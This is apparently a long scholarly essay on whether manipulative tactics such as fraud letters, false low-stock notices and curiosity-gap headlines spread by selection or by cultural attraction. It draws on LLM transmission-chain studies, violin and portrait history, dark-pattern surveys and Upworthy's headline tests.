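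Human memory can't explain the pattern in ChatGPT, which had the full text at each step and was told to leave things out. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that the pattern comes from the training material. People have long preferred to repeat certain kinds of content, so the writing a model learns from will contain a lot of it. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't examine the training material. If it's correct, a model can reproduce the results of human preferences without having the psychology behind them.

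Most of the change took place in the first summary. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, used much longer chains and found that texts could also change a good deal later. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama and Mistral. Starting from 20 texts written by people, they asked the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran five 50-step chains for every combination of model, task and text, 1,800 in all. At each step, software measured how toxic, positive, long and difficult to read the text was.

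To find attractors, they fitted a straight line relating a text's value at the start of a chain to its value at the end:

final value = I + s × initial value

Suppose that positivity runs from 0 to 1, I is 0.4 and s is 0.2. A text that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. If this text starts another chain of 50 steps, it ends at about 0.52, and further chains bring it closer to 0.5. A text that starts at 0.1 approaches 0.5 from below. The attractor's position is the value that the formula leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s), which here is 0.5. Its strength is 1 − s, or 0.8, because each chain removes 80% of the remaining distance to the attractor.

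By this measure every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. It was stronger for toxicity, which quickly fell almost to zero, than for the other three properties. Differences between models after the first step did not always predict later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, one Mistral model's output was at first less toxic than a small Llama model's, but after nine steps the Llama model's output was much less toxic.

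The measure doesn't quite match the usual idea of an attractor, because strength indicates how little the final texts depend on the originals, not how tightly they cluster. If the final texts were scattered at random, regardless of the originals, s would be zero and the attractor would have the maximum strength of 1. The measure also gives only one position, even when the texts form more than one cluster. With the two Llama models, positivity ended up concentrated around two values, so the calculated attractor might lie between them, where there are few texts.

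The finding about open tasks still seems useful for thinking about tactics. A request to write a headline or an advertisement leaves a model far more freedom than a request to rephrase one, so its own tendencies may matter more. Perez and colleagues also compared models trained only to predict text with versions that developers had trained further. The further training made attraction stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty. So some of a model's tendencies may come from training that rewards particular outputs, rather than from the human texts it first learned from.

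Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the figures may not apply to current ones. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) is one later study of how information survives when AI systems pass it to one another. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 social experiments based on classic studies and found evidence against using them as substitutes for people. Models that judged social situations accurately could still fail to reproduce what people in the original studies had done, and models did worse in experiments with longer chains of cause and effect. Results from a chain of models are therefore evidence only about models, unless someone has run the same experiment on people, as with the stories that Acerbi and Stubbersfield used.

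### Attractive content and manipulative tactics

These experiments support the idea that people tend to favour certain content, especially negative content, when they pass things on. A seller or headline writer who wants attention could use this tendency. Favoured content becomes part of a tactic when a writer adds or keeps it because of what it will make the reader do. Someone who remembers the lost jackpot when retelling the casino story isn't using a tactic, because they aren't trying to get anything out of the next participant.

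The usual scoring method is also badly suited to the curiosity gap, which works by withholding information. If a participant in a recall chain wrote that a woman hit the jackpot and "couldn't believe what the casino did next", the researchers would count a missing detail, just as they would if the participant had forgotten the ending.

No participant in these experiments profited from influencing another, but some of the material and tasks came close to sales talk or persuasion. One of the texts that Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave to ChatGPT was a consumer report on a new running shoe, written to help a friend decide whether to buy it rather than to sell it. ChatGPT mostly kept the warnings, such as the risk of a sprained ankle, as people had before it. Altay and Mercier used arguments for vaccination, which are meant to persuade. According to Stubbersfield, people were more willing to share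 positively worded arguments but didn't remember them any better, so it is risky to predict the spread of persuasive messages from memory alone. Acerbi also mentions a chain in which participants had the story in front of them and could rewrite it to appeal more to the next reader, which is much closer to what a headline writer does.

An experiment on manipulative tactics would have to give participants that incentive. They could play shopkeepers who each have 400 pairs of shoes in stock and earn a small bonus for every pair they sell. Other participants would play the buyers, with a little money of their own to spend or keep. Each shopkeeper would see earlier shopkeepers' notices before writing one. The first notices would be plain and accurate, except that in some groups one of them would claim that only two pairs were left. The researchers would then vary what the shopkeepers know and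 whether they have a choice:

| | One earlier notice to work from | Several earlier notices to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| No sales figures | Do shopkeepers make up a false shortage unprompted? | Do they prefer notices with a false shortage to plain ones? |
| True sales figures | Do they make one up more often when it sells? | Do they copy whatever sold best? |
| Sales figures shuffled at random | Do they follow the figures even when these are meaningless? | Do they copy notices that were only lucky? |

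If false shortages became common in all six conditions and at the same rate, the shopkeepers would not be responding to success, and attraction without feedback would be the best explanation. If they became common only where shopkeepers saw true figures, success would be causing the spread. The right-hand column would also let researchers measure selection and transformation separately, because they would know which notice each shopkeeper chose and how much he changed it. An odd but harmless phrase in some of the first notices would help to show whether people copied the wording or only the idea. The shuffled figures are included because shopkeepers might follow any number they see, in which case a useless notice could spread as easily as an effective one.

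Such an experiment would have a problem even with more participants, because almost all of them would have shopped online and seen hundreds of low-stock notices. A participant who made up a false shortage without any sales figures might be remembering a notice that had once worked on her. The researchers could avoid this by creating an unfamiliar market in which buyers have a weakness that no existing sales trick exploits, and seeing whether the sellers find it. They would learn how a new trick spreads, but historians would still have to trace the origin of the low-stock notice.

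## Historical records and surveys of sales tricks

Historians studying a sales trick usually have the letters, advertisements or web pages that people produced, but not the earlier examples those people had seen. Researchers can rarely tell from one item whether its maker copied or reconstructed an earlier example, so they look for patterns across many dated items. Some of the most careful work of this kind concerns violins and portraits rather than sales tricks.

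### Violin sound holes

Air moves in and out of a violin through two f-shaped slits in its top, called f-holes. Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, calculated how the shape of the opening affects the instrument's lowest resonance, which strengthens its low notes. Airflow depends on the length of the opening's edge, not its area, so a long, thin slit works better than a circle of the same area. Over several centuries, makers of the violin's ancestors went from plain circles to f-holes, which roughly doubled the power efficiency of this resonance. Measurements of 470 violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona show that f-holes then grew about 30% longer between roughly 1550 and 1750, which raised the power by about another 60%.

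Nia and colleagues asked whether the makers could have achieved this without planning it. Holes cut by hand vary slightly by accident. If makers always copy the violin with the longest holes out of N recent ones, the average length can grow each year by

(expected longest of N − average) / T

where T is the number of years between one generation of violins and the next. Suppose accidental errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm. The longer of two violins then exceeds the average by about 0.56 mm. The researchers assumed ten generations a year, so the holes could lengthen by 5.6 mm a year. The real increase was only about 0.1 mm a year. By the researchers' own estimates of error, no rate of change before the nineteenth century was more than a tenth of the limit for a pool of two. Accidents and an occasional preference for the better instrument would have been enough.

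The limit would be lower if the generations were longer. Slow change also doesn't rule out planning, and Nia and colleagues allow that makers may have made small deliberate changes no bigger than their accidental ones. Attraction could have contributed too. If makers tended to cut each hole slightly longer than the one they were copying, the holes would have lengthened without anyone preferring one violin to another. But it is hard to see how a single habit could have led makers through a series of quite different, increasingly efficient shapes.

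The better reason to favour selection is that the advantage of a long edge is hard to work out but easy to hear. Mesoudi argues that there are too many possible shapes for one maker to find the best by trial and error in a lifetime. Nicholas Makris, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin* that we can't know whether makers understood the value of a slender hole, but they knew which instrument was better to copy. The two known attempts at planning did badly. The scientists Savart and Chanot designed new violins from their own theories in 1817 and 1819, and their sound holes gave about 23% and 17% less power at this resonance than the classical ones.

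### Portraits that look at the viewer

Morin found that Renaissance painters increasingly showed their sitters looking straight out of the picture. He connects this with a preference for direct gaze that psychologists have observed in babies and adults. If each painter tended to turn his sitters' eyes towards the viewer more often than the painters he copied had, the change resulted from attraction. Mesoudi objected that selective copying by young painters would produce the same trend.

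Morin points out that younger painters produced more direct-gaze portraits than their elders, despite the prestige of famous older painters. This counts against the idea that painters simply copied the most admired masters. It doesn't rule out Mesoudi's alternative, in which novices could copy a direct gaze because they like it, whoever painted it. A better test would compare painters with their teachers. If pupils who had seen little other work used the direct gaze more than their teachers did, they must have changed what they learned. However, most painters had seen plenty of other work.

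*Revisiting the Renaissance gaze through the eyes of machine learning* used face-analysis software on more than 2,000 digitised pictures, including religious works and Japanese prints. It confirmed the Renaissance shift but found that the trend reversed after 1600. A preference that babies have presumably didn't vanish in 1600, so something else must have changed, and it may also have contributed to the earlier rise. Gazes in religious works became more averted, which suggests that a picture's purpose mattered as well as the viewer's psychology.

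A less noticeable habit provides better evidence for attraction. Sperber, in *Looking at portraits with an eye to evolutionary psychology*, describes a study of 1,831 profile portraits by 582 European painters. People pay more attention to what is in front of a person than to what is behind, so he and his colleagues predicted that painters would leave slightly more space in front of the sitter. They found this even in centuries when the convention was to centre the sitter, and they correctly predicted that the effect would be stronger once that convention relaxed. The bias was too small for most people to notice, so painters are unlikely to have chosen which works to imitate because of it. They could still have favoured compositions that felt right without knowing why. The data come only from Europe, where painters learned from one another.

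The two best cases, the violin and the profile portrait, suggest signs of selection and attraction to look for in a sales trick. Selection is more plausible if the trick works for reasons its users couldn't have worked out, and attraction is more plausible if people keep making the same small change that nobody taught them.

### The Spanish Prisoner

In the Spanish Prisoner fraud, a stranger writes to offer a share of a fortune in return for a small advance payment. The historian Robert Whitaker writes in *Proto-Spam* (The Appendix, 2013) that the sender poses as a respectable person who can't provide the money himself, usually because he is in prison or ill. The MIT Press Reader's *A Brief History of the Internet's Favorite Scam* retells a version in which the King of Spain has locked up a rich and beautiful woman, and the victim has to help pay for bribes, guides and supplies for a journey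 through the mountains.

The Spanish Prisoner scam is at least two centuries old. Wikipedia's entry on it cites a description in the memoirs of Eugène François Vidocq, a French criminal who became a detective. Priceonomics quotes an 1898 New York Times article, "An Old Swindle Revived", which describes letters that closely resemble many modern scam emails. By the 1980s fraudsters in Nigeria were running similar schemes by post and fax, and email versions followed.

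The Spanish setting is probably a sign of copying. WNYC Studios' *spanish prisoner* reports that swindlers in Britain often wrote the letters but made them look as if they came from Spain. The fraud needs a distant prison, but a Portuguese one would have done just as well, so swindlers who invented it independently should have chosen a variety of countries. The choice of Spain did have some use, because war made a captive there believable during the Napoleonic period. By the time of the 1898 article, Spain and the United States were close to another war, so American victims may have found Spain newly convincing.

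It is harder to show that the Nigerian letters descend from the Spanish ones. Both use a fortune, an obstacle and a fee, but a clever swindler could easily work out that plan on his own. To get money from a stranger, he has to promise a good deal in return, and then he has to explain why someone with a fortune needs help with a small expense. Writers who call the email the latest version of the old letter are pointing out a resemblance, and Sperber objected to memes because resemblance alone doesn't establish descent. Letters from the intervening decades with the same odd phrases, or a fraudster's testimony about who taught him, would be much better evidence.

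We can tell that fraudsters copy emails without tracing each message's ancestors, since one sender can distribute thousands of identical messages. According to The Appendix, the spread of these messages, known as 419 scams after a section of the Nigerian criminal code, encouraged the development of spam filters. Filters add a second kind of selection, because a message has to get past them before it can mislead a reader. Some of its wording may therefore have survived because it helps the message get through.

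Whatever its ancestry, the fraud gives its users clear feedback, because victims either send money or they don't. A swindler who never received a payment would have little reason to keep sending letters. So past success probably helped keep the letter in use, even if each generation of swindlers rebuilt it. It is much less certain whether the letter did better than other frauds. Newspapers and the police were more likely to notice frauds that became common, and those that failed after a dozen letters may have left no trace, which is the survivorship bias Bahna warned about.

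### Counting tricks on shopping websites

Shopping websites are much easier to sample than old letters. The crawl by Mathur and colleagues, which produced the figures on false stock notices, found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types on 1,254 websites, about 11% of those examined. The researchers regard this as a minimum because their method detected only text and covered only product, cart and checkout pages. They checked three common types for deception by revisiting sites every four hours for five days or reading the code behind the messages:

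| Type of message | Instances | Websites | Instances found deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stock | 632 | 581 | 17 |
| Countdown timer | 393 | 361 | 157 |
| Activity of other customers | 313 | 264 | 29 |

About 40% of the timers were deceptive, compared with fewer than 3% of the stock notices. The researchers could identify a false timer by letting it run out and seeing whether the offer was still there, but they had no way to check how much stock a seller had. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that sellers are more honest about stock.

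Many shops get these messages from the same few suppliers, so similar notices need not have been invented separately. Starting from notices such as "Abigail from Michigan just bought a new stereo system", Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside suppliers, whose code was present on 1,066 of the shopping websites. The largest, Beeketing, was on 406. Ten of the 22 also claimed to offer scarcity messages, and twelve urgency messages. One supplier, Boost, had a page titled "Fake it till you make it" about creating fake orders. A shop that carries a supplier's code doesn't necessarily use every feature, and only 264 sites displayed activity messages.

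The suppliers also make it harder to tell why the notices spread. A shop owner may choose a product because it raised sales elsewhere, or because the supplier promised that it would. Three suppliers used activity notices on their own websites to sell their products to shop owners. A notice could therefore spread because it persuades shop owners, even if it has little effect on shoppers.

Some of the wording gives better clues. The researchers found testimonials on a hockey website that also appeared on another site under different customers' names. The two sites could hardly have written them independently, so one copied the other or both used the same source. Buttons that shame people for declining an offer vary more. Many begin with "No thanks" and continue with an absurd admission, such as that the customer enjoys paying full price or can't stand fun. The writers seem to have kept a formula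 and made up the ending, as we would expect if they had seen such a button and then rebuilt it.

It is risky to conclude much from how uniform the wording is across the whole collection. Mathur and colleagues found their examples by having software group similar pieces of text, and they ignored words that appeared in fewer than 100 pieces, so their method was more likely to find tricks in standard wording than tricks phrased unusually. They published the data, so other researchers could at least compare the messages with the suppliers' standard texts.

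More popular websites were also more likely to contain dark patterns. Large shops may learn more from testing designs because they have more customers. They can also afford more outside services, and the designs may even have helped some of them to grow. One crawl can't separate these explanations because it doesn't show whether the popularity or the dark patterns came first. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) reuses the 2019 data and describes later surveys of other services, including one that found 297 dark patterns in cookie notices. That survey extends the evidence to another kind of page but doesn't show how the shops acquired their dark patterns. To find out, researchers would have to revisit the same shops over several years and record when each dark pattern appeared, changed or disappeared.

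### The argument from accumulated design

Some selectionists think the form of a practice can be evidence of selection even when nobody can trace its ancestors. The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis make this argument about the witch-hunts of early modern Europe. Over time, beliefs about witches acquired several parts that together kept the persecutions going. People thought witches met at secret gatherings called sabbaths, so interrogators had a reason to ask each suspect who else had been there. Suspects named others under torture, so one trial could lead to several more. Because the persecutors sincerely believed in the danger and hardly anyone benefited, Boudry and Hofhuis conclude that nobody designed this system. In their view, versions of the belief that happened to produce more trials lasted longer and accumulated, much as a virus can evolve at the expense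 of its host.

The argument depends on detailed fit, the absence of a designer, and harm to the people who hold the belief. Harm makes it unlikely that people adopted the practice for their own good, but on its own it is weak evidence of selection. Bloodletting harmed patients, yet participants in transmission chains turned a story about an accidental cut into one about bloodletting without any selection among stories. The argument therefore relies mainly on the claim that many well-fitted parts accumulated without a plan.

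An attractionist can reply that each part came naturally to people who already held the others. An interrogator who believes in a conspiracy will ask about accomplices, whether or not that question has led to more trials in the past. Faithful transmission also doesn't show that people copy selectively. Morin compares culture to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy darker than the original until the page is completely black, after which it copies the page perfectly. People may likewise pass on a belief accurately because it already suits their minds. Because a black page has no parts, the comparison explains how a simple form stays the same better than it explains how a complicated one came together.

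Lewens instead replies that selection is only one process that can produce the pattern of gradual accumulation. Francis Crick and James Watson relied on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins, who used methods that earlier scientists had developed. Their knowledge of DNA accumulated, but much of that accumulation came through reasoning. Lewens also questions the standard example of manioc. The Tukanoan people of Amazonia wait two days before they cook manioc bread, and he argues that blind copying can't explain how such a technique began. He gives more weight to people's judgement and to a widespread taste for fermented food. On this view, selection, attraction and deliberate improvement may all contribute to a complicated practice.

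The argument from accumulated design is weaker still for sales tricks. A seller who posts a false stock notice expects to gain from it, whereas a persecutor who spread a belief in witches could harm his own community. The seller's victims are other people, and they don't pass the trick on, so ordinary self-interest can explain why sellers adopt it. Boost's advertisement for fake orders also shows that some designers of these tools know what they are making.

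The low-stock notice is just a short sentence and a number, so it has very little detail to explain. A fake version needs only a rule for making the number fall. The fraud letter is more elaborate. The prison explains why the owner can't fetch the money, the danger of revealing his identity discourages the victim from asking anyone about him, and the difficult escape gives reasons for further payments. These parts fit together well, but an intelligent swindler could have thought of each one by imagining the victim's next question. A violin maker couldn't have worked out the acoustics of a slit by imagination alone.

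The letters might still have improved gradually, as swindlers added new parts. Historians could test this by dating as many letters as possible and noting which parts each contains. If the oldest letters asked for money with hardly any story, and the prison, the secrecy and the extra expenses appeared one at a time, then no single swindler invented the whole letter. As with other forms that improve gradually, this wouldn't show whether swindlers copied the best letters or each learned from their own failures.

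### The most likely histories

Of the four ways a tactic can persist, the fraud letter best fits the one where people see something work and rebuild it. Swindlers kept the plan but changed the prisoner, the country and the medium. Direct copying of successful versions must also explain much of the letter's persistence, at least since email. We can be fairly confident that success mattered, because few people would keep up a crime that never paid. It is much less certain that the Nigerian letters descend in an unbroken line from those of Vidocq's time, but this uncertainty matters only for theories of function that require copying. On Origgi and Sperber's account, it is enough that earlier frauds of this type misled people and that swindlers continued them for that reason.

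Shops probably came to use false scarcity in more than one way. Eight ran copies of an outside supplier's script for fake stock counts. If the supplier kept selling the script because it increased sales, these shops belong with the sellers who copy what works. The other nine generated false figures with code on their own sites. Their owners may have seen such notices elsewhere and rebuilt them, which seems the best guess because the trick is so common and easy to imitate. Some may have thought of it alone and kept it because sales rose. Others may never have checked whether it made any difference, in which case its success would not explain why they kept it.

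So it is quite likely that many shops got the notice from others, but only a guess that they did so because it sold more shoes. The suppliers are best placed to find out, because they know which shops removed a notice after trying it, and some must know what had happened to those shops' sales.

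## Headline tests and the spread of clickbait

Outsiders can't check which stock notices raised sales, but they can check which Upworthy headlines drew clicks, because the company that merged with Upworthy in 2017 gave researchers the test records. In these A/B tests, software randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story, and editors normally kept the one that drew the most clicks per showing. Because the assignment was random, a large enough difference in clicks must have come from the headlines rather than the readers.

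### The Upworthy archive

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran from January 2013 to April 2015. The tests compared 150,817 "packages", each a headline and an image. Upworthy showed the packages about 538 million times and received 8.2 million clicks.

Upworthy ran one test at a time, usually in a sidebar next to another article. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and decided when to stop. If they disliked the results, they could write new packages and test again, and they sometimes published a package other than the most-clicked one. The dashboard also showed a figure called "significance", which compared a package with earlier ones on the same pages. Engineers kept changing its formula, and it was unrelated to statistical significance.

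Some of the tests were also faulty. Matias (2024) reports that Upworthy probably failed to randomise properly between June 2013 and January 2014, which affects 22% of the archive. The likely cause was a cache, a store of ready-made pages, which seems to have given every visitor the same version for a while and then switched to the next. Matias and his colleagues alerted seven research teams that had published causal research using the archive. The teams repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

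### What made readers click

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used 12,448 of the tests to find out whether emotional words affect clicks. On average, readers clicked on a headline 1.39% of the times they saw it. Each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of a headline of average length by a relative 2.3%, which would take a rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. Each positive word lowered the rate by 1.0%.

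Sad words in headlines raised clicks slightly, but fearful words lowered them, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and angry words made no clear difference. Robertson and colleagues point out that earlier studies linking fear and anger to online success mostly looked at sharing. People share in public and may think about how it makes them look, whereas they usually click in private.

The evidence on curiosity gaps was contradictory before anyone analysed them in the archive. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) list nine earlier results in *When curiosity gaps backfire*. Curiosity headlines did better than summaries in two, worse in three, and no differently in four. For example, Scacco and Muddiman (2019) found in *The curiosity effect* that readers of nine local newspaper websites favoured summaries. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the results conflicted because researchers had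 classified each headline as either having a curiosity gap or not, when the effect depends on how much the headline leaves out.

They therefore scored headlines for concreteness on a scale from 0 to 5, by averaging scores for the words. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. In 8,977 tests, they compared headlines for the same story with the same image. The effect of concreteness depended on the other headlines in the test:

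| Headlines in the test | Predicted click rate of a vaguer headline | Predicted click rate of a more concrete headline |
|---|---|---|
| Very vague on average | 0.86% | 0.91% |
| Very concrete on average | 1.17% | 1.06% |

These are the extremes. They estimate that writers could have gained clicks by being vaguer in about half of the tests and more concrete in about 9%. In the rest, concreteness made no reliable difference. Peter Koechley made much the same point in 2012, in a passage Scott quotes: "Too vague, and nobody cares. Too specific, and nobody needs to click."

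But concreteness is only a rough measure of a curiosity gap. One of Upworthy's early successes was a video it renamed "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". Most of the important words are concrete, but the headline still leaves out what the couple got. Upworthy's visitors may also have liked such headlines more than most people do, since many had arrived by clicking on one.

Simple wording had an even smaller effect. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed 7,371 headline tests from the Washington Post and 22,664 from Upworthy. They compared the simplest and most complex headlines in each test. The difference in simplicity explained about 0.3% of the variation in the difference in clicks at the Post, and about 0.05% at Upworthy. Small differences can still matter to a large newspaper. Shulman and colleagues calculate that raising the click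 rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would bring the Post over 200,000 more reads, if each of its 70 million monthly visitors read three stories.

### What the writers supplied

A test can only compare headlines that somebody has written. If writers have similar ideas of what makes a good headline, attraction will make their drafts alike before any reader sees them. Selection comes afterwards, when the test helps determine which draft survives.

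An example from Robertson and colleagues shows how much the first stage can determine. Upworthy tested four headlines for a story about a girl looking at cartoons of children. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" had a click rate of 0.83%, and one that ended "But It Still Crushed Me" had the highest rate, 1.10%. All four left out what the girl had been asked. Upworthy would have published a curiosity-gap headline whichever one won, so the test result can't be the reason the headline had a gap.

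This may have happened often. Matias and colleagues report that Upworthy's staff had no concept of a control group and tested whatever they thought would be most influential. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines per story, but the average test had fewer than five packages, so staff eliminated most drafts themselves. This was also a form of selection, but it depended on what staff expected readers to like rather than on readers' behavior.

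The archive includes 78,232 packages that Upworthy never tested, many of them drafts that writers or editors had rejected. Researchers could use these to estimate how much each stage contributed to the frequency of curiosity gaps. If curiosity gaps are as common in the rejected drafts as in the winning headlines, their frequency is mostly due to attraction, which acted before selection began. If they become more common at each stage, selection also increased their frequency.

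A single test also selects only very weakly for small differences in wording. The average package received about 3,600 showings and 54 clicks. If two headlines are equally good except that one has an extra negative word, that word adds 2.3% more clicks on average, or just over one click. Chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about ten clicks in either direction, so the headline with the negative word would win only about 55% of the time. Such a small advantage could add up over thousands of tests, but only if the winners influenced what people wrote next.

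### From one winner to a formula

When a headline wins a test, the result explains why one story has that headline. For the next writer to use the same formula, somebody has to learn from the result or copy the winner.

Some evidence suggests that Upworthy's staff learned from results. The video about the lesbians' baby was originally called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". Aubin Le Quéré and Matias report that it attracted 17 million views under its new title, and that this was one of the first times the founders saw the tactic succeed. They are unlikely to have ignored that. But they had no comparison, so they couldn't have known how many of those views were due to the title.

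Other evidence suggests that the learning was limited. Upworthy's headlines used positive words slightly more often than negative ones, although positive words reduced clicks, and many headlines were too concrete to attract the most readers. Staff may have accepted a few lost clicks because Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet. They also could hardly have noticed a 1% or 2% effect on a dashboard that showed one test at a time. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that writers may have learned from earlier tests and stopped trying some kinds of headline. Data Collaboratives' *Upworthy Research Archive*, a description of the data for researchers, suggests studying whether firms learn from experiments over time.

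The archive could help answer this because many of the tests had nearly random outcomes. Some phrases must have won narrowly through good luck, and others lost narrowly through bad luck. If writers used a phrase more often after a narrow win than after a narrow loss, they were responding to the results. If they used it equally often, the tests affected which individual headlines ran without making the phrase more common.

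According to Matias and colleagues, many other publishers adopted styles similar to those of Upworthy's most widely shared stories. By the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined. Rivals could see this success but not the tests behind it, so they couldn't tell whether a story had spread because of its headline, its image, its subject or the way Facebook ranked it. By imitating popular stories, they were selecting among styles, but they could have spread a useless phrase as easily as an effective one.

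Upworthy tested its headlines on people already on its website, while imitators hoping for Facebook traffic had to interest people who were looking at their friends' news. A headline that won on Upworthy's site might not have been the best one for Facebook.

### Explaining clickbait from the mind

Attractionists attribute the success of such material to its fit with human psychology. *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation* (Acerbi, 2019) examined 260 articles from 26 websites known for hoaxes and false news. About half of the articles were negative and only 9% were positive. The study also found that 86% contained at least one of seven features, including threats, disgusting details, sex and gossip, that should appeal to people. Acerbi argues that false stories have an advantage because their writers aren't bound by the facts and can make them as appealing as they like.

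The writer of a curiosity-gap headline has some of the same freedom. She can promise that an answer is heartbreaking or astonishing, and readers can't check until they click. The article itself may be accurate.

Acerbi's results are consistent with attraction but don't establish it. He didn't compare the stories with true ones, which may be nearly as negative and full of gossip, and he didn't measure how successful each article was. He also says that authors needn't have made their stories appealing on purpose, since websites with unappealing stories may have attracted few visitors and disappeared, which would be selection among websites. The "cognitive attraction" in his title refers to psychological appeal, which can be part of an explanation based on either attraction or selection. Acerbi also notes that sharing a link online reproduces the message almost exactly, which leaves little room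 for people to reconstruct it.

Scott's explanation uses relevance theory, which Sperber developed with the linguist Deirdre Wilson. In this theory, people look for information that will improve their understanding of the world without requiring too much effort. They also assume that anyone who addresses them has something to say that is worth the effort of listening. When a headline writer mentions a surprising fact without stating it, readers assume that the fact is worth knowing and click, even when they have learned from experience to expect little.

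This mainly explains how readers respond, but it also suggests how writers could arrive at the same form independently. Scott points out that headline writers can't know who will read their work, so they have to write for an imagined audience. They know from ordinary conversation that people expect a speaker to have a point, so they can guess what will happen if they delay it. Scott also mentions research on Danish news websites by Blom and Hansen, who found that commercial tabloids and free commercial sites were especially likely to use headlines that refer forward to something in the article, as "This is why she left" does. Danish writers couldn't have just reused English wording, so they either thought of the device themselves or borrowed the idea and found their own words for it.

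But writers can't always tell what readers want. Shulman and colleagues gave the same experiment to 524 members of the public and 249 professional writers, about half of whom were current or former journalists. The public preferred simple headlines and remembered them better, but the professionals did neither. When shown six pairs of headlines that the Post had tested, the professionals picked the winner about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

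The professionals had all signed up for a webinar on effective writing, so they may not be typical. But the result is a problem for the idea that writers know readers' preferences because they share them. If headlines became simpler because readers like simple headlines, that preference probably influenced writers through click counts or because they copied successful headlines. Curiosity may be different, since everyone has teased a friend with a piece of news, but few people find out which of two wordings a friend would have preferred.

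### Two decades of headlines

Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *The evolution of online news headlines*, tracked about 40 million headlines from English-language news outlets around the world over two decades. Many, though not all, of the features that earlier research had linked to online success became more common. Headlines grew longer and more negative, at serious newspapers as well as less reputable outlets, and across different countries and political leanings.

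Nickl and colleagues think this may show that headlines adapted to the online environment. An abstract of an earlier version of *The Evolution of Online News Headlines* compares publishers to market vendors shouting for attention, and argues that a coherent change in what the vendors shout would indicate adaptation. But vendors could all change their cries in the same way because they each found out what sells, copied the busiest stall, or expected a crowded market to call for a more dramatic cry. The last explanation is cultural attraction without feedback from customers.

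Some of the changes may have little to do with clicks. The Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, a summary of the study, also mentions cheaper online production and a general change in style. Headlines also serve a different purpose now. *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment* contrasts people who bought a newspaper and scanned its headlines with people who come across a single article on social media and need more information about what it is. Editors may also have let headlines grow longer because websites have more room than a printed column.

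The tests don't settle why headlines became longer. Robertson and colleagues found that longer headlines drew more clicks at Upworthy, but Shulman and colleagues found no such benefit at the Post. Tracking a feature that reduced clicks would be more informative. If words expressing fear became more common at publishers whose own tests showed that such words reduced clicks, the selection of successful headlines could hardly explain the increase.

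### How a formula wears out

Upworthy's later headlines drew fewer clicks than its earlier ones. The decline was much larger than any effect of emotional words. In Robertson and colleagues' model, an increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of negative words raised the odds of a click by 1.5%, while publishing a headline one standard deviation later lowered them by about 27%. The researchers suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new and that readers gradually got used to it.

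That is plausible, but Upworthy couldn't randomise the date, and its audience and page layout also changed over those two years. The decline is also an average for all its headlines, so it doesn't show that curiosity-gap headlines lost their advantage over plain ones. Researchers could compare the two kinds within each test and see whether the difference shrank over the two years.

In March 2015 Koechley apologised for Upworthy's influence, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and promised to change. In 2016 Facebook announced that it had altered its rankings to make headlines in styles associated with Upworthy less visible. This would have made the formula less profitable even if readers were as curious as ever, so if publishers used fewer such headlines afterwards, that wouldn't show that readers had grown tired of them.

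There are other signs that readers have become more wary. Scott (2023) writes that people can easily recognise classic clickbait by its exaggerated and formulaic language, and that a newer kind looks more like an ordinary news headline. Jodłowiec (2022), in *Deceptive clickbaits in the relevance-theoretic lens*, compares this newer kind to a joke, because the writer leads readers to an exciting interpretation that turns out to be wrong. A headline might read "Singer says goodbye to husband" when the husband is only leaving for a two-week tour. Readers who have learned to avoid "You won't believe" headlines may not notice anything suspicious in this one.

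Attraction alone doesn't predict this kind of change if the attraction comes from a stable feature of the mind. People still dislike unanswered questions, so writers who rely on their own curiosity should keep producing the same headlines. Selection explains a decline more easily, because publishers who follow their click counts will drop a formula once it stops working. But the theory of selection doesn't imply that a formula must stop working. That comes from an additional claim that readers learn to recognise what has disappointed them.

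An attractionist can use the same claim, because headline writers are also readers and may avoid a phrase they are sick of without looking at any figures. If selection explains the phrase's decline, publishers that test headlines should abandon it before those that don't, but if writers are tired of it, testing should make little difference.

Clickbait phrases probably lose their effect sooner than the curiosity gap they rely on. Readers can learn to recognise "You won't believe" after seeing it a few dozen times, but learning not to be curious is much harder. Writers can always find another way to phrase a headline that withholds the answer. Selection could therefore remove one phrase after another while attraction keeps bringing the curiosity gap back.

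### Whether clickbait has a selected function

Clickbait is most likely to have a selected function at publishers that test their headlines. If a curiosity-gap headline beats a plain one and writers produce more like it as a result, they have kept the formula over a rival because it drew clicks. This meets the requirements even of theories of function that demand both copying and competition. At the Washington Post, software installs the winning headline, so nobody has to understand why it won.

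When every headline in a test has a curiosity gap, as in the one about the girl and the cartoons, the result can give a function only to the winning wording. The gap may still have a function if staff had stopped submitting plain headlines because earlier ones had failed. Upworthy's founders saw the tactic succeed early and made it central to their work, so the gap probably had the selected function of attracting clicks there. The evidence is weaker for smaller features such as negative words, because it isn't clear that anyone noticed their effect.

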